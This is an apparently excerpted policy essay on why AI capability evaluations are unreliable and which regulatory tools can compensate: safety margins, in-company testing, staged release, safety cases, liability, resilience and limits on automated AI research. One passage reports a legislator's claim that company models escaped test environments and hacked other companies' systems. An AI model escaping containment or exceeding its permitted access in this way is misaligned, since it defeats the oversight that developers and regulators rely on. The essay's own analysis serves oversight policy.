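Some researchers think governments expect too much of evaluations. In *Declare and Justify*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024) list the conditions that must hold for a clean result to show that a model is safe. The developer must have thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm, its test tasks must be good proxies for the real ones, and its staff must have brought out the model's full ability. A company that uses the result to decide how to train its next model must also assume it can forecast that model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, and that regulators should require them to try.

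*What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) accepts that tests can establish a minimum level of ability, but denies that current methods can establish a maximum. AISI's results on its hardest network largely support this view, because the Astra models' successes showed that they had the ability to complete it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's failures didn't show that it lacked that ability.

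Gabriel Mukobi (2024) argues in *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* that even an accurate test can change nothing, because companies may not keep their commitments and governments may not enforce them. Some risks also depend on the world around a model, so watching how people use it may reveal more than testing it in isolation. Evaluations can also do harm, for example by drawing attention to dangerous uses or taking up staff who could have done more valuable safety work. Anthropic's rewritten threshold and Amazon's discovery after release are the kinds of events he had in mind, but OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra clearly counts against his argument.

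Whether an imperfect test is better than none, as its defenders usually argue, depends on what a company would do without it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If companies would otherwise release all 100 without extra safeguards, the test cuts the number of dangerous models released without them from ten to three. But if companies would otherwise put safeguards on all 100, and the test leads them to drop safeguards for the models that pass, that number rises from zero to three.

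For most dangers, companies have no general legal duty to add strong safeguards to an untested model, so the tests probably help. Chemical and biological weapons are becoming an exception. Anthropic has committed to keeping its existing protections against them or replacing them with stronger ones, and no longer waits for each new model to fail a test. If a test misses the ability, little harm results because the safeguards are already in place. Automated AI research has no such default safeguards. Anthropic promises measures including closer monitoring of its own AI development once its models reach the threshold for that ability, but the company itself would have to decide that they had reached it.

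## What can regulators do if capabilities are only partly predictable and measurable?

Regulators can test more often and act earlier when forecasts are poor. If the tests themselves are poor, regulators can demand more evidence from developers and limit the harm that an undetected capability can do. Seven options are under discussion, and they suit different kinds of uncertainty.

| Option | Helps most when | Fails when |
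|---|---|---|
| Safety margin below the danger level | Abilities grow at a roughly known rate | An ability jumps past the margin |
| Repeated tests | Nobody can forecast when an ability will arrive | Every test has the same blind spot |
| Staged release with incident reports | Problems appear only in real use | The first failure is a disaster |
| Safety cases | A clean test result leaves serious doubt | Nobody can say how much evidence is enough |
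| Liability | Developers know more than regulators | The damage exceeds what a developer can pay |
| Resilience | Nobody knows which model or attacker will do harm | Society adapts more slowly than AI improves |
| Limits on growth, or a halt | No test is reliable enough | Some developers ignore the limits |

### How far below the danger level should the alarm be?

A safety margin makes safeguards compulsory before a model reaches the level of ability that regulators consider dangerous. It has to allow for progress before the next test and for any ability that the last test missed. If ability doubles every d months, tests come every t months, and weak elicitation may hide a factor of f, then

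alarm level = danger level / (2^(t/d) × f)

Suppose that ability doubles every four months and tests happen every six months. Ability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. If imperfect elicitation may also make measured ability as little as half of true ability, the alarm must be below the danger level by a factor of about 5.7. The 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated for software tasks gives a slightly smaller margin, a factor of 5.4. The table uses that doubling time and assumes, for illustration, that regulators consider a 40-hour time horizon dangerous.

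| Months between tests | Factor that elicitation may hide | Margin | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 17 hours |
| 6 | 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 hours |
| 12 | 2 | 14.5 | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 7 | 18.8 | 2.1 hours |

The factor of seven in the last row is realistic, since AISI's hacking tests showed about that much difference between a low and a high token limit. Better elicitation can therefore shrink the margin more than frequent testing does. The formula also assumes that developers can add safeguards immediately. If safeguards take three months to build, t increases from six months to nine, and the margin in the second row rises from 5.4 to 8.8.

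The drawback is that safeguards start early. If the tests in the second row have missed nothing, a model at the alarm level is about ten months of progress away from the danger level. Its developer may spend most of a year paying for protection that nobody needs yet, while less careful competitors avoid the expense.

Any margin of this kind fails if the jump between models is large enough. Suppose one model has a horizon of 7 hours, just below the alarm, and the next, tested six months later, has a horizon of 60. The first test raises no alarm, and the second model is already past the danger level when it is tested. A margin of 10 would have caught this jump but could miss one twice as large. Some abilities also have no level five times below the dangerous one. If a network either learns a method or doesn't, as with Zhao and colleagues' addition networks, a model about to acquire the ability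 may score the same zero as one nowhere near it.

The best argument against relying on margins alone is that Anthropic once promised such a margin but couldn't make the predictions needed to set it.

### Testing more often, from inside the company

Regulators can rely less on forecasts if they test models constantly. Tests during training can detect an ability before the model is finished, and tests after release can detect gains from new tools and scaffolds. Both require much more access than companies are currently required to give.

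The draft SAFE AI Act, from three members of the House of Representatives, would provide that access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, points out that companies' models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A test just before release would come too late to prevent such incidents. Senator Adam Schiff had called in September for independent monitors inside companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

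Schiff's own bill, the MONITOR Act, and a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, leave the testing to independent verification organisations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet. It points out that much of the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed industry could attract more money and talent. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers will have a reason to be lenient that government evaluators would not.

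Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) combines the two approaches. It proposes internal tests, independent assessment and, for the most advanced models, compulsory government testing before release. Microsoft also wants governments to set safety standards and pay for better testing methods, but wants them to build on practices companies have already developed.

Critics doubt that regulators can rely on the tests this heavily yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. It calls the blueprint "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". If a law requires audits before anyone has agreed what auditors should check, the auditors will probably check only paperwork.

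Repeating a test reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability by chance. If each test has a 30% chance of missing the ability, three independent tests will all miss it less than 3% of the time. But repeating the test won't help if it misses the ability because nobody knows the right prompt.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a new model to a small group of users first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. This is most useful for failures that are too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 uses. A first stage of 10,000 uses would have a 63% chance of revealing the problem and would produce about one harmful answer on average. Going straight to 100 million uses would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

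This works only if someone notices the failure and reports it. Microsoft proposes mandatory reporting of critical incidents and legal protection for companies that share information about near misses and other warning signs. Near misses are useful because they show, before anyone is hurt, how a safeguard can fail.

The developer must also be able to withdraw the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Microsoft proposes that high-consequence systems have a "safety brake" that is controlled from outside. Neither measure would work on copies people have already downloaded, so a developer who publishes a model's weights can't reverse that stage of the release.

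Early users are also unrepresentative of later ones. A developer tends to choose people it trusts, who are unlikely to try to make a weapon. Staged release therefore gives better evidence about accidents than about misuse, and it does not protect against a harm so large that one occurrence is unacceptable.

### Making the developer prove that a model is safe

In a safety case, a developer argues that its system is safe enough, with evidence for each step, and a regulator decides whether to accept the argument. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. For an AI model, the developer might argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, or that safeguards would prevent it from doing so.

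An argument from weakness depends on elicitation, which is difficult. An argument from safeguards can avoid much of this difficulty, because the developer can assume that the model is an expert hacker and show that it has no way to reach anything important. Microsoft's proposals for AI agents would suit this argument. Each agent would have an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires, and controls outside the model would enforce those limits. The developer would still have to measure how well the controls work, which is also hard but doesn't require a complete list of what the model can do.

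Safety cases also determine who bears the burden of doubt. In the previous section's invented example, ten of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches seven of them with no false alarms. Three of the 93 models that pass are still dangerous, so a model that passes has a 3.2% chance of being dangerous.

| Rule | What happens to the 93 models that pass | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
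|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove that a model is dangerous | All go ahead | 3 | 0 |
| The developer must show that the risk is below 1% | All wait | 0 | 90 |

The two rules lead to opposite decisions from the same evidence. To get the risk below 1%, the test would have to detect about 91% of dangerous models. A strict rule therefore gives developers a strong reason to pay for better tests. Until they have those tests, though, the rule holds up 30 safe models for every dangerous one.

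The SAFE AI sponsors want developers to bear more of this burden. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among them, says that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The draft would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The MONITOR Act goes further in one respect, by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it has no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

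A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders in September for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argues that voluntary openness goes "only as far as tech companies will allow".

Companies, including some that stress safety, have pushed for weaker rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic then promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

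The most serious objection to approval rules is that nobody knows what standard a model should have to meet. The Washington Examiner article observes that experts can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Without a standard, a regulator has to rely on judgment, and companies can't predict the result. Senators have already complained about this in the current voluntary system. The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) criticises unpredictable decisions and opaque standards for judging national security risk. Schiff signed that letter four months before he introduced the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in effect formalising the administration's approach. A statute could at least require officials to publish their criteria,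 but someone would still have to work out what those criteria should be.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability doesn't require regulators to predict anything. A company that has to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to look for dangers that regulators have never heard of, and it usually has better information than they do.

The form of liability matters when capabilities are hard to foresee. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a duty normally requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A company whose model suddenly acquired a new skill could argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. The rule can also discourage testing, because a company that discovers a danger can no longer say it didn't know.

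The SAFE AI draft seems to avoid this problem by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so failing to foresee an action would be a weak excuse. This gives developers a strong incentive to prevent such actions, but it may also lead them to withhold useful agents whose behaviour they can't fully control.

Others would rely on ordinary courts instead of new safety rules. Ball's draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require transparency from frontier developers and strengthen the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It would also create a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations. Judges would then respond to harms after they happened, so nobody would need to list them in advance.

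Liability works badly for the largest harms. It can't compensate people who have died, and it gives companies too little financial reason to prevent damage that exceeds their worth. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $500 million a year, and it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the gap, but insurers would want to know the probability of the damage, which nobody can measure.

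### Making society harder to hurt

Resilience means preparing the rest of society to withstand harm from AI. For example, hospitals can fix known software flaws faster, and companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and what the sequences do. These measures help even if testers misjudged a model or never tested it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models or restricting access will be enough. They think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the pace of model improvement will.

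Kapoor and colleagues want existing institutions to change as well as survive. In drug development, for example, they ask whether regulators could make clinical trials faster without making them less safe, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers. People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly tend to overlook that trials take years, and those who point this out often don't ask how to shorten them.

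They also plan frequent tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, to get early warning if AI starts to automate its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that frontier agents had written.

Microsoft's report treats the period between a breakthrough and its spread as time to prepare. If open-weight models stayed about seven months behind on a new hacking skill, as they did on one of AISI's simulated networks, an organisation that could fix the relevant weaknesses in three months would have four months to spare, while one that took a year would be exposed for five. If a dangerous skill first appeared in an open model, nobody would have that time to prepare.

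Resilience work has funding, but there is little agreement on what it includes. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". A vague goal makes it easy to count almost any spending as a success. But many parts of resilience are easier to measure than a model's abilities. For example, an inspector can find out how many days a hospital takes to install an urgent update, or whether a water company can run its pumps without the internet.

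The main objection is that AI may improve too fast for this. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI may bring quite different changes. If so, institutions that take a decade to reform may never catch up. For some harms, attackers also have an advantage whatever defenders do. For example, releasing a new virus is much quicker than vaccinating a continent against it.

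### Slowing down or stopping

Supporters of a pause argue that if one mistake could be irreversible, and no test can show that a more powerful model lacks a dangerous ability, developers should wait until a test can. A pause also requires less knowledge than the other options. Inspectors would have to count chips and track large training runs, which is difficult but much easier than finding every ability in a finished model.

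Most current proposals are narrower than a full halt, and many concern AI that develops further AI. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on this subject. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A bill responding to the statement would direct CAISI to monitor how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help.

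Other proposals would impose limits directly:

- The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI require companies to set and obey bounds on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.
- Microsoft wants stricter limits on AI research as it becomes more autonomous, with the power to restrict computing resources if necessary. It also wants legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, according to Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*.
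- California lawmakers introduced a package in December that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).
- Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence altogether, though in September senators said that neither his proposal nor its rivals were moving, as noted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

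Slower growth makes safety margins more practical. If a limit on capability growth lengthened the doubling time from 4.2 months to 12, tests every six months would need a margin of 2.8 instead of 5.4. But such a limit needs a measure of capability, and the choice of measure can decide whether the limit has any effect. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a limit on pretraining loss would hardly have slowed OpenAI, while a limit on Epoch AI's index could have slowed it a lot. Limits on compute are easier to check but don't cover improvements that come from better methods.

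Timing is also a problem. Under the SAFE AI draft, the government could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling at their recent rate, they would grow nearly 20-fold in that period.

A halt has large drawbacks. Patients would wait longer for drugs that AI might help find, and a country that stopped alone might lose its lead to one that didn't. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. They think these people share the AI industry's mistaken belief that superintelligence would overcome every human obstacle.

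Halting the training of new models also has technical difficulties. People could still improve existing models with better tools and scaffolds, and research and chips might accumulate during the halt. The first models trained afterwards could then improve abruptly, much as gw suggests OpenAI's did after two years of trouble with pretraining. Safety margins work least well when improvement is sudden. A gradual restart would reduce that danger.

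### Why people draw opposite conclusions from emergence

Some people use the claim that capabilities are emergent to argue for early restrictions, since a dangerous ability could appear without warning. Microsoft makes a similar argument in its report, saying that the difficulty of prediction "strengthens the case" for building rules before a severe crisis. Others use the same claim to argue that legislators should wait for real harm, because a law aimed at predicted dangers is guesswork if nobody can foresee what models will do. A policy like Ball's learning period fits this second argument well.

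Neither conclusion follows from emergence alone. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, H the harm it would do, and R the cost of restricting the model. If the restriction would prevent the harm, it is worth its cost when

p × H > R

If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost of the restriction, a probability of harm above 0.1% is enough to justify the restriction. If the harm would be only twice the cost, the probability has to be above 50%. Emergence makes this probability hard to estimate, but it doesn't make it high or low, and it doesn't change the size of the harm or the cost of the restriction.

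The argument for precaution therefore also depends on the premise that the possible harm is so large, or so hard to reverse, that even a small and uncertain probability of it justifies acting early. The sceptical argument depends on the premise that harm will first appear on a small scale, while people can still correct it. It also requires rules to be based on prediction, but many are based on measurement instead.

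Which premise is more plausible depends on the danger. The sceptics have a good case when a model writes misleading advertisements, because people will complain early and a regulator can order the company to stop. Their case is weaker when a model helps someone make a contagious virus, because the first clear evidence of that ability may be an outbreak.
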